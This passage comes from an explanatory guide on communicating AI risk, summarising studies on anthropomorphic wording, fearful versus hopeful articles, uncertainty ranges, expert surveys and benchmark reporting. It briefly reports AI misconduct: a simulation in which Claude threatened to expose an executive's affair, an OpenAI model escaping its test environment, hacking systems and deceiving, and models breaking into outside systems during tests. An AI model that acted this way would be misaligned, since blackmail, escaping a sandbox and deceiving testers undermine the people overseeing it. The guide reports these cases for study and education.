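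| Which model was it? | Sydney described itself as a chat mode of OpenAI Codex, but Microsoft had built it on a version of GPT-4. |
| Does it happen again? | LaMDA told Lemoine that it was a person and told Tiku that it was not. |

A single transcript chosen from several attempts can make a chatbot seem calmer or more hostile than it is. mirobin shared a conversation in which Bing had not turned hostile, so a reader who saw only that transcript would have thought the chatbot calmer than it was. The model can also change without notice. After 17 February nobody could have repeated Roose's two-hour conversation in a single session, so failing to reproduce it then would not have cast doubt on his account.

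Shanahan and colleagues suggest regenerating a chatbot's reply several times. This is the most useful check, and anyone can do it. If the answers differ widely, the chatbot is probably making them up. Even if the answers stay much the same, they may still be false.

A chatbot playing a deceptive character could also give consistent answers, so the researchers propose questioning it in different contexts. They imagine a chatbot selling used cars that lies about a car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age. Each conversation looks plausible, but a tester who plays both buyers will catch the lies.

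## What do the wording and tone of a message about AI change?

People who read that AI "thinks" and "decides" form much the same views about its effect on society as people who read a neutral description. The claims in a message matter more than this wording. Articles about catastrophic risk make readers more pessimistic about AI in a single sitting. A frightening article raises perceived risk more than a hopeful one does, but it doesn't increase support for regulation any more than the hopeful one.

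### Does human-like wording inflate beliefs about AI?

Critics argue that journalists and companies mislead the public when they describe AI in human terms. The linguist Emily Bender has objected to the word "hallucination" for a model's false statements because it may suggest that the model perceives and experiences things. Other critics argue that such language makes AI seem more capable than it is, which increases fears about jobs and encourages officials to use AI for serious purposes such as police facial recognition. They also worry that children, elderly people and people with illnesses will rely on AI too much.

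These arguments depend on the assumption that wording changes what people believe. Few experiments had tested this before Betty Li Hou and three colleagues did in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They gave Americans with no background in computer science three articles each, totaling seven or eight pages. The articles explained either large language models or recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films on Netflix and products on Amazon.

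The researchers edited each set of articles into two versions with the same content. In the human-like version, they used verbs that people associate with humans and described the AI as acting by itself. In the neutral version, they replaced those verbs or described the AI as a tool someone uses. For example, readers of the human-like version read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while readers of the neutral version read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

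A separate group read three unedited articles about catastrophic risk. One reported the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and another described a simulation in which the AI model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair. The final sample was 815 people, including 97 in this group. The table shows how much each group's average answers changed after reading, on a five-point scale.

| Belief | Language models, human-like wording | Language models, neutral wording | Recommendation systems, human-like wording | Recommendation systems, neutral wording | Catastrophic risk |
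|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society is positive | +0.13 | +0.13 | +0.10 | +0.05 | -0.40 |
| Safety testing works | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.16 | +0.13 | -0.32 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | -0.29 | -0.41 | -0.75 | -0.69 | -0.14 |

The two wordings had very similar effects, while the articles on catastrophic risk made people rate AI's social impact lower and trust safety testing less.

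In the last row, lower agreement after the reading doesn't necessarily mean less worry about losing control, because the researchers asked different, more extreme questions afterwards. For example, people first judged whether humans may come to rely on AI too much, and later whether humans may become unable to turn it off. Agreement fell in every group, but least among people who had read about catastrophic risk. Compared with the other readers, they seem to have become more worried about losing control.

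### What the Bayes factors show

Hou and colleagues measured the strength of their evidence with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor shows how many times more probable the results would be under one hypothesis than under another. Unlike a conventional significance test, it can provide evidence that something has no effect.

The Bayes factor here compares the hypothesis that wording made no difference with the hypothesis that it made a difference in either direction, typically of about half a point or less on a five-point scale. By convention, a Bayes factor below 3 is inconclusive, one above 3 is moderate evidence for the favoured hypothesis, and one above 10 is strong evidence.

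| Belief | Human-like compared with neutral wording | Before and after reading about catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society | 8.2 in favour of no difference | 147,324 in favour of a change |
| Whether safety testing works | 8.0 in favour of no difference | 37 in favour of a change |
| Whether humans may lose control | 7.1 in favour of no difference | 1.5 in favour of no change |
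| Whether AI will replace people at work | 9.2 in favour of no difference | 7.0 in favour of no change |

The figure of 7.1 means the results were 7.1 times as probable if wording makes no difference to this belief as if it makes some. Someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now be about 88% confident that wording makes no difference. Across both technologies, the results favoured no difference for 12 of the 13 outcomes. They were inconclusive for the other, whether AI will become as good as human teachers.

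The evidence against smaller effects is much weaker. When the researchers analysed language models and recommendation systems separately, 17 of the 26 comparisons favoured no difference. When they repeated the analysis assuming that any effects would be half as large, only five did. None of the 26 supported an effect under either assumption. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that wording shifts opinion by half a point, but it could easily have missed a shift of a tenth of a point. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that small effects could matter if people encounter such language every day for years.

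The catastrophic-risk articles may also have made people describe AI in more human terms. Participants wrote a short description of a chatbot conversation before and after reading, and those who had read about catastrophe used more human-like phrases the second time. The evidence is inconclusive by Hou and colleagues' own standard, with a Bayes factor of only 2.7, although they call it strong.

The researchers conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. That is plausible, but the articles on catastrophic risk differed from the others in both. They contained alarming claims in an alarming tone, and the researchers had not removed the articles' human-like wording. To separate the effects of tone and content, researchers have to vary the tone deliberately.

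### Videos that present AI as a companion

A short video can change people's beliefs about what AI is like. In November 2024, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues randomly assigned 470 Americans without specialist knowledge to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video (*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, 2025). The "machine" video explained that language models work by predicting the next word, the "tool" video suggested everyday uses for them, and the "companion" video presented them as social partners that could genuinely connect with people.

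Participants then rated how fully language models possess 40 mental capacities, and answered some other questions, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Companion video | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacities | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| How human-like language models are | 2.62 | 2.15 |

The companion video raised ratings of AI's capacity for both thinking and feeling by about half a point, although even its viewers mostly doubted that AI has emotions. The effect remained when the researchers left out five capacities the video had mentioned, so people were not just repeating what they had heard. A second experiment nine months later, with 604 people, produced the same effect.

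This video may have had an effect when human-like wording had almost none partly because the video made a claim about AI, while Hou and colleagues changed the verbs but not the claims. The two teams also asked about different beliefs. A video about AI as a companion bears directly on whether AI has a mind, but it contains little information about whether safety testing works or who will lose their job. In earlier surveys, people who saw more of a mind in AI tended to feel less threatened by it, so changing one belief does not necessarily change the other. Researchers could test both explanations by presenting the same claims about companionship in human-like and neutral wording, then asking people whether AI has a mind and how dangerous it is.

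These experiments give little support to the critics' worry about excessive trust. People who watched the companion video trusted the output of language models less (4.3) than people who watched the tool video (4.8). In the second experiment, participants answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious AI system called Theta, whose answers were sometimes wrong or self-contradictory. They gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, and the rate hardly varied with the video they had seen.

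The machine video helped in one situation, when Theta contradicted itself. People who had watched it agreed with Theta 57% of the time, compared with 62% for all participants. Knowing how a language model produces text may make people slightly more alert to its mistakes. A teacher can explain how it does so in five minutes, without telling students what to feel about AI.

### Fearful and hopeful articles

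Johanna Roniger tested the effect of tone for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or none. All three articles explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems might cause a catastrophe, either through human misuse or by getting out of control. The fearful article covered only the risks. The hopeful one highlighted promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

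| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| How high is the existential risk from AI? | The fearful article raised ratings most, then the mixed one, then the hopeful one |
| Was the article credible? | Readers found the fearful article less credible |
| Should a federal agency regulate AI? | All three articles raised support, and the hopeful one had the highest average, but the differences between them could be chance |
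| Should companies pause some AI development for six months? | The fearful article raised support most |
| Do you intend to read or talk more about AI risk? | The fearful and hopeful articles both raised intentions slightly |

The fearful article mostly changed how many people chose the two ends of the seven-point risk scale. Of those who read it, 9% called the risk extremely high, compared with 2% of those who read nothing. Its readers were also only a third as likely as those who read nothing to call the risk extremely low.

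People who felt more fear supported regulation more, yet readers of the hopeful article supported it at least as much as readers of the fearful one. Roniger suggests that readers of the hopeful article found it more believable and thought regulation was more likely to work. Someone who is terrified of AI may see no point in a new agency if they think nothing can stop the danger.

But Roniger measured people's fear and their belief that regulation works after they had read an article. She did not randomly assign either one. People who already thought AI was dangerous may have felt more fear as they read, so fear may be partly a result of their beliefs. The experiment is therefore better evidence of each article's effects than of whether fear or belief in regulation produced them.

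Roniger's study is also weak evidence about tone in general, because it used only one article for each tone. A commenter on her summary pointed out that something other than emotion could explain the differences. Roniger replied that she had written the articles herself to keep them comparable, but that they "most certainly" differed in other ways. The hopeful article told readers about efforts to reduce the risk, and that information could have affected them as well as the tone. Nobody knows whether an article that described the same efforts gloomily would have worked better than one that described unsolved problems cheerfully.

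Roniger also warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses, which makes chance findings more likely. She found it hard to make solid recommendations from the study alone, and mostly advises communicators to think about what they intend and what their messages might do. This matters because her results suggest that a campaigner who wants support for a pause might need a different article from one who wants support for a regulator.

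### A Harvard audience before and after a talk

An hour of argument can also change people's estimates of the danger from AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on an evening event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Afterward, the audience asked questions.

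Audience members estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

The 20-point rise in the median makes the event seem more persuasive than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers used the middle of each range as the estimate, so the median jumped 20 points when the middle person's answer moved into the next range. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer.

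Newcomers moved the most.

| How much people had heard about the topic before | Number of people | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | -4 points |

The simplest explanation for the newcomers' larger shift is that they heard arguments the others already knew. A lower starting point does not explain it, because the four groups had given similar estimates beforehand. The fall in the experts' estimates comes from only two people, who could have changed their minds for any reason.

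People also became more confident in their estimates, by an average of 0.3 points on a five-point scale. The rise was largest among those who had heard only a little about the topic (0.8 points). Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had gained clarity. But newcomers could equally have become more confident without becoming more accurate, because they had just spent an hour with one skilled advocate and had little other knowledge to test his arguments against.

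The audience was far from typical. People had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and their average estimate before the talk was already much higher than the 16% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in a 2023 survey. Only about half of the roughly 180 people present answered both times. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although their answers were anonymous. The study had no comparison group, and the two people on stage wrote it, so both had an interest in the event's success. The change may still have been real, but a similar talk might have a different effect on people who would never have bought the book.

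The Harvard survey also asked whether preventing extinction by AI should be a global priority, alongside other large dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%. The wording comes from a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war may put some people off. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, several respondents objected that those dangers are much more serious. One wrote that AI risk was worth considering, but "not to that extreme". A person can therefore reject the statement and still think AI is dangerous.

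Both the Harvard study and Roniger's experiment measured people's views straight after the message. In a pilot study, Noah Wilson similarly found that 52% of people became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risk after reading a three-minute article on superintelligence. These changes may fade within days, or last if people read more about the subject.

### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

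Some critics think people should say less about existential risk, however persuasive the arguments are. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about a future "AI doomsday" when AI already poses risks. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar case in *Scientific American*. They worry that frightening stories about the future distract from biased decisions, misinformation and other harms AI causes now.

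*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this idea in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ only in subject.

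Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who had read them also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing such harms (0.18 points).

One result fits the critics' argument. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms, if they occurred, 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests they had run. In the larger third experiment, they found a small difference in the opposite direction, which could also be due to chance. So the result in the second experiment was probably a fluke, or at least not a reliable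 effect.

People thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe, whatever they had read. But they rated the impact of existential risks about the same as the impact of present ones, which is odd, since human extinction would be far worse than misinformation. Perhaps they gave catastrophe a moderate score because they found it hard to imagine something they considered unlikely. If so, the ratings may not show how severe they thought a catastrophe would be.

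The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make individuals care less about bias or job losses. The commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in taking them to show that the claim of distraction is simply untrue. Participants could rate every risk highly, but a newspaper has limited space and a parliament has limited time, so talk of extinction could still crowd out other subjects there, even if every reader and legislator remained worried about both. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says more carefully that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

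### Which messages make people want to act?

Campaigners need people to believe that a risk exists and to act on it, for example by signing a petition. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction are the wrong way to get people to act. They believe that existential risk is real, but that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to relate to a danger nobody has experienced. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public to support rules for AI.

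To test this, they wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. This method, known as maximum difference scaling, prevents people from calling every message compelling.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, weapons of mass destruction, then inequality and mental health, and finally existential risk. Existential risk ranked last or second-to-last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

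The test can help someone choose one of these 18 messages for a leaflet, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's. It only ranks the messages against one another, so it can't show whether the last-placed message persuades nobody or almost as many people as the first. The researchers did not measure beliefs before and after, or check whether anybody signed or wrote anything. In their focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to political action, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility.

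Three messages are also too few to represent a theme. One message sharply lowered the average for mental health. In it, a speaker recalled that AI had been a good therapist "until it made me doubt what's even real anymore". Without that message, mental health would have scored in the middle. A better message about existential risk might have shifted that theme's average by a similar amount.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups held in July and August 2026. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message. In the first round, they heard that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

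For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Risks that had seemed like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible to them.

This fits Trippenbach and colleagues' claim that the 1983 nuclear war film *The Day After* moved the public because many people still remembered bombed cities. If people resist warnings about AI because nothing like what they describe has ever happened, a real incident may give them something to relate to. But the incident does not show that AI will cause extinction, and a communicator who treats it as if it did is relying on the audience not to notice.

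The focus groups are weaker evidence than an experiment. Engagious did not randomly assign people to hear one script or the other, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds. For example, the new version acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which may have made some sceptics more receptive. The incident was also in the news at the time. Researchers could instead randomly assign people to read about the incident, the chief executives' warnings or neither, then ask how likely they think a catastrophe is.

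Participants in the first round supported six specific policies, such as government tests and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. Campaigners might therefore choose to talk about jobs and children instead of catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend something similar, hoping that public demand will then lead to measures against all of AI's risks. However, a law that keeps children away from companion chatbots would do little to control a much more powerful system. People might also feel deceived if they later discovered that a campaign about jobs was mainly about extinction.

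### Do these messages distress young people?

Messages about AI risk may frighten people without helping them understand it, though the evidence of distress is much weaker than the evidence on persuasion. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) analysed 2,428 posts from two Reddit communities, one about the dangers of AI and one about chatbot addiction. Language models sorted the posts by theme, and another program labelled the emotions in them. Posts about losing control of AI and about technical risks contained the most fear. In one, a user feared that an advanced system might learn to manipulate or modify humans to increase its own reward.

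These posts show that some people are seriously afraid of what AI might do. But the researchers chose communities where people discuss AI's harms, so the posts can't show how common such fear is. They also don't show what caused it, since alarming articles may frighten people or attract those who are already afraid. Reddit does not reveal users' ages, so nobody can tell how many posts came from young people.

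The best figures on young people come from the Seismic Foundation's survey of about 10,000 adults in the United States and four European countries in June 2025. Among students, 57% said they felt daunted by the future, and 60% were concerned that they would struggle to find work in a world with AI. Feeling daunted is milder than feeling distressed, and the students may have been thinking of rent or the climate as well as AI. Their worries may also have come from watching older friends look for jobs rather than from campaigners.

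No known experiment has tested whether a lesson or article about AI risk causes lasting distress in teenagers. The possibility is still worth taking seriously, because 15-year-olds in a class, unlike the audience at Harvard, did not choose to attend, and one frightened student matters even if the average student is fine. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning classes to different versions of a lesson and asking about students' sleep and worry a month later.

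For now, a teacher has less reason than a campaigner to choose the most frightening version. In Roniger's experiment, readers found the article that described efforts to reduce the risk more credible than the purely fearful one, and it did no worse at winning support for regulation. A lesson could include such efforts, provided the teacher doesn't exaggerate how well they are working. It could also describe a real incident in enough detail for students to see what the AI did and did not do.

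Teachers can check the lesson's effect by asking students before and after it how likely they think a particular harm is and, separately, how worried they feel. If worry rises sharply while the likelihood estimates stay the same, the lesson has frightened students without changing their beliefs about the risk.

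## How can a teacher or communicator state what is uncertain about AI?

A teacher or communicator who quotes an uncertain figure about AI should usually add a range, a date and a note of who produced it. In other fields, people trust a number with a range almost as much as a number alone, but they trust it noticeably less when told only that it is uncertain. Researchers have barely tested this with messages about AI, where much of the uncertainty comes from disagreement among experts rather than imprecise measurements.

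### Does admitting uncertainty reduce trust?

Scientists and journalists often leave out uncertainty because they fear it will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this fear in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. Some read only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also read that the true figure lay between 1,413,000 and 1,555,000, or that there was "some uncertainty" and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

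| Average rating (1 to 7) | Estimate only | Estimate with a range | Estimate with a verbal statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

In this experiment, the small fall in trust with a range could be due to chance. Across the four online experiments, a range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for the verbal statement. The range made almost no difference to trust in the source.

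A range may reduce trust less than a phrase like "some uncertainty" because it limits how wrong the number could be. Giving a central figure too seems to help. In the third experiment, people trusted a reported fall in unemployment less when it was given as "between 17,000 and 215,000" than when it was given as 116,000, but their trust hardly changed when the same range followed the 116,000 figure. Adding only the word "estimated" didn't affect trust, but it didn't make people see the number as uncertain either.

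The researchers then changed a live article on the BBC News website. Some readers saw that unemployment had risen to an estimated 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)". They noticed the uncertainty, and they trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as other readers did.

These figures were about the present, but many claims about AI are forecasts. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested both in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. They told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care, and also gave some of them a range of 10% to 34%. The range reduced trust in the number only slightly and did not affect trust in the source. The result closest to a forecast about AI comes from their second study, of 2,309 people in the UK, which found a similarly small effect for projections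 of future deaths.

People can react in opposite ways when a communicator states uncertainty. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier studies in which 25% to 49% of participants saw a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% saw it as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence. Overall, though, stating uncertainty seems to have little or no effect on trust in the source. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect. Only seven of the studies were free of major flaws in their methods, and most involved invented communicators, so the results may not predict how a class responds to a teacher it knows.

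In *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) reviewed 43 articles and found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly increased credibility (by 0.09 standard deviations), while reporting disagreement between experts had a small negative effect (0.12). *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication* found no study in which disagreement had a positive effect.

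This makes it risky to apply the results about ranges to AI catastrophe. The COVID-19 range came from data on patients, while a range for the chance of human extinction comes from people's opinions, and readers may react to it as they react to disagreement among experts. Some loss of trust would also be reasonable, because when experts contradict one another, at least one must be wrong.

Admitting uncertainty may protect trust when the facts change. In an experiment that the psychologist Charlotte Dries described in Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), people read a health authority's statement about a vaccine called CraVAX and then learned that it was wrong. Those who had read a version that expressed uncertainty lost less trust in the authority. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a similar result for COVID-19 vaccines. If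 the same is true for AI, it will matter because a true statement about what AI can do may be false six months later.

People's existing beliefs may affect how they react to uncertainty. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) propose that uncertainty lowers people's trust in evidence when it agrees with what they already think. Someone who fears AI might then resent a caveat attached to an alarming figure. But when van der Bles and colleagues tested a number about immigration, people for and against immigration reacted to the uncertainty in much the same way.

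### What people understand by "likely"

Words such as "likely" are a poor substitute for numbers because people interpret them so differently. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "very likely" as a probability above 90%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 people in Illinois to read 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and estimate the probabilities they were meant to convey. A quarter of them took "very likely" to mean less than 70%.

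Some participants could look up the official definitions, which helped only a little. Printing the range next to each term helped more and reduced the share of estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%. For "very unlikely", the median estimate was 33% without the numbers and 17% with them, still well above the IPCC's limit of 10%. Clumsy wording may explain part of this error, since one sentence called it very unlikely that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent".

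A later study in 24 countries found the same general pattern. Most people took "very likely" to mean about 70%, according to Fordham University. Adding numbers to the terms doubled how often people interpreted the most extreme ones correctly.

A teacher who calls a 5% risk "very unlikely" may therefore leave some students thinking of 20% or 30%. Adding the number, as in "very unlikely (about 5%)", is safer. Budescu and colleagues also recommend defining the event precisely. Two people who disagree about the chance of an "AI disaster" may be imagining different events, such as a stock market crash and the end of humanity. This advice comes from experiments about climate change, not AI, but there is no obvious reason why "likely" would be clearer in a sentence about AI.

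### One survey in three sentences

The most widely quoted figures on extinction come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), for which Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. They asked 1,321 of the researchers how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

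The two figures differ because a few high answers raise the mean much more than the median. If five researchers answered 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 63%, their median would be 5% and their mean 16.2%, so a writer can choose whichever figure suits the story.

| | Sentence | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated | "Scientists say there is a one-in-six chance that AI will wipe us out." | It presents the mean as something scientists agree on, and leaves out the possibility that people survive but lose control. |
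| Understated | "AI experts think the danger of extinction is negligible." | A 5% chance of extinction is not negligible, and many researchers gave a much higher figure. |
| Accurate | "In a 2023 survey, half of AI researchers put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5% or less. The average was 16%, because some gave much higher figures." | It is long, and it doesn't mention who declined to answer. |

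A longer article should mention that only 15% of the invited researchers took part. This is normal for a large survey of experts, but those who are worried about AI or dismissive of its risks may be over-represented.

The answers also depended on the wording. Grace and colleagues asked different groups of researchers three versions of the question.

| Version of the question | People | Median | Mean |
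|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause the outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second version should have lower figures than the first, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction and can't be more probable than all the ways combined. The 2022 survey produced the same odd result, which makes chance a less plausible explanation. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. Whatever the reason, these estimates are less precise than the decimal point in 16.2% suggests.

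AI experts are not necessarily good forecasters. In the same survey, the researchers' combined forecast was a 50% chance that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, as Live Science reported. The researchers' mistake about mathematics is a reason to present their estimates of extinction as informed guesses, though it doesn't show that those estimates are too low.

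Newer surveys have not settled the matter. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey mentions a further round in 2024, but its results had not yet appeared at the time. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers people who tried to predict a year of AI development. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to outperform humans at everything would have "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction, whereas only 38% of the researchers in the 2023 survey put the chance of such outcomes at 10% or more. But Epoch AI compares its forecasters to junior professionals in the AI safety community, so the gap may reflect who answered rather than a change of mind. Their median predictions about AI research benchmarks were mostly accurate, which counts in their favour, but predicting benchmark scores a year ahead is very different from predicting human extinction.

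Some forecasts depend on a condition that is easy to leave out. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* estimated a roughly 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress was rapid. A headline that left out that condition would overstate the danger. The Harvard survey's question was also conditional on AI companies proceeding largely unimpeded, so its median of 50% before the talk is not directly comparable with the researchers' 5%.

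Researchers have also asked AI models the extinction question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) covers 241 models from 33 developers. Someone could easily turn that title into "AI admits it might destroy us". The models learned from human writing, which may well include reports of the 2023 survey, so their answers are not independent evidence about the risk.

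### One perfect score and one missed standard

Claims about what AI can do need the same care. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning. That month, the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six recent models on tasks from the group's own work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task.

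A communicator could use the first result to write that AI now reasons perfectly, or the second to write that it still can't do an office job. Both sentences would mislead. An accurate report might read:

"In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and 70.3% in the standard setup. That month, Epoch AI found that none of six models, including Astra, met the standard for staff on any of the tasks they were given."

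Scores depend on the test setup. With the standard setup, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, so a reader who heard only about the 100% would probably have guessed wrongly which model did better under the same conditions. The date matters just as much. Leading models scored below 1% when the test came out in March 2026, so a teacher using slides from that spring would have been badly out of date by the end of the year.

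A model can fall short of Epoch AI's standard and still be useful. When people graded the models' work against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The results on the reasoning test and the research tasks are compatible because a reasoning test has problems with clear solutions, whereas Epoch AI's research tasks required models to pick out the key findings, which they struggled to do.

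Lay people may underestimate AI's capability more often than they overestimate it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts from spring 2026 of when AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) and 2037 among the public.

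### How 100 experts write about disagreement

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, is a useful model of how to describe disagreement. More than 100 experts, led by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wrote it with the backing of over 30 countries. They state what the evidence supports, then describe where experts disagree. On loss of control, they judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for the worst outcomes but were improving in relevant ways, and they reported that experts disagree about how likely such outcomes are. They also considered it plausible that AI progress would slow down, continue at the same rate or accelerate sharply by 2030, and did not choose between these possibilities.

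A teacher can state what is uncertain about AI in one sentence that says what most experts accept, what they dispute and why. Without the reason, students may assume that one side is foolish or dishonest. For example, experts disagree about AI catastrophe partly because nobody has observed one, so they must argue from theory, experiments on weaker systems and comparisons with other technologies.

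Telling people that disagreement is normal in science may also help. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* cites research in which people found tentative results less credible, but this link disappeared after they read a message arguing that it is acceptable for results to be tentative. The researchers did not vary how tentative the results were, so this is only a promising idea.

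The report's use of phrases such as "some experts" is a weakness, because they could describe 5% of experts or 95%. A communicator can instead give figures from the survey by Grace and colleagues, in which between 41% and 51% of researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment. The report's February judgement of existing systems also needs a date beside it, because months after publication several companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests.

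### Do lessons about AI change trust or fear?

In the 2023 survey, 55% of the AI researchers asked attributed people's concerns about future AI risks "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. If they are right, teaching people about AI should make them calmer. Yet researchers who had thought more about AI risks tended to give higher estimates of them. Thinking about the risks may have made them more worried, or worried people may think about the risks more.

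Knowledge is more clearly linked to enthusiasm for using AI. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* that people who knew less about AI were generally more open to using it. They were more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe when it did things that seem to require human qualities. Differences in how capable or ethical people thought AI was, or how much they feared its effect on humanity, did not explain the link.

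A lesson on how chatbots work might therefore reduce people's awe, and with it some of AI's appeal, without changing their fear. But a link between existing knowledge and openness to AI doesn't show what a lesson would do, because people who know a lot about AI may also differ from others in many other ways, such as having jobs that AI could replace.

The "machine" video by Chen and colleagues is closer to a test of teaching. It made viewers slightly more cautious when an AI contradicted itself, but this benefit concerns trust in a system's answers. It is still unknown whether lessons about AI change how dangerous people think it is.

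### Why a chatbot sounds surer than it should

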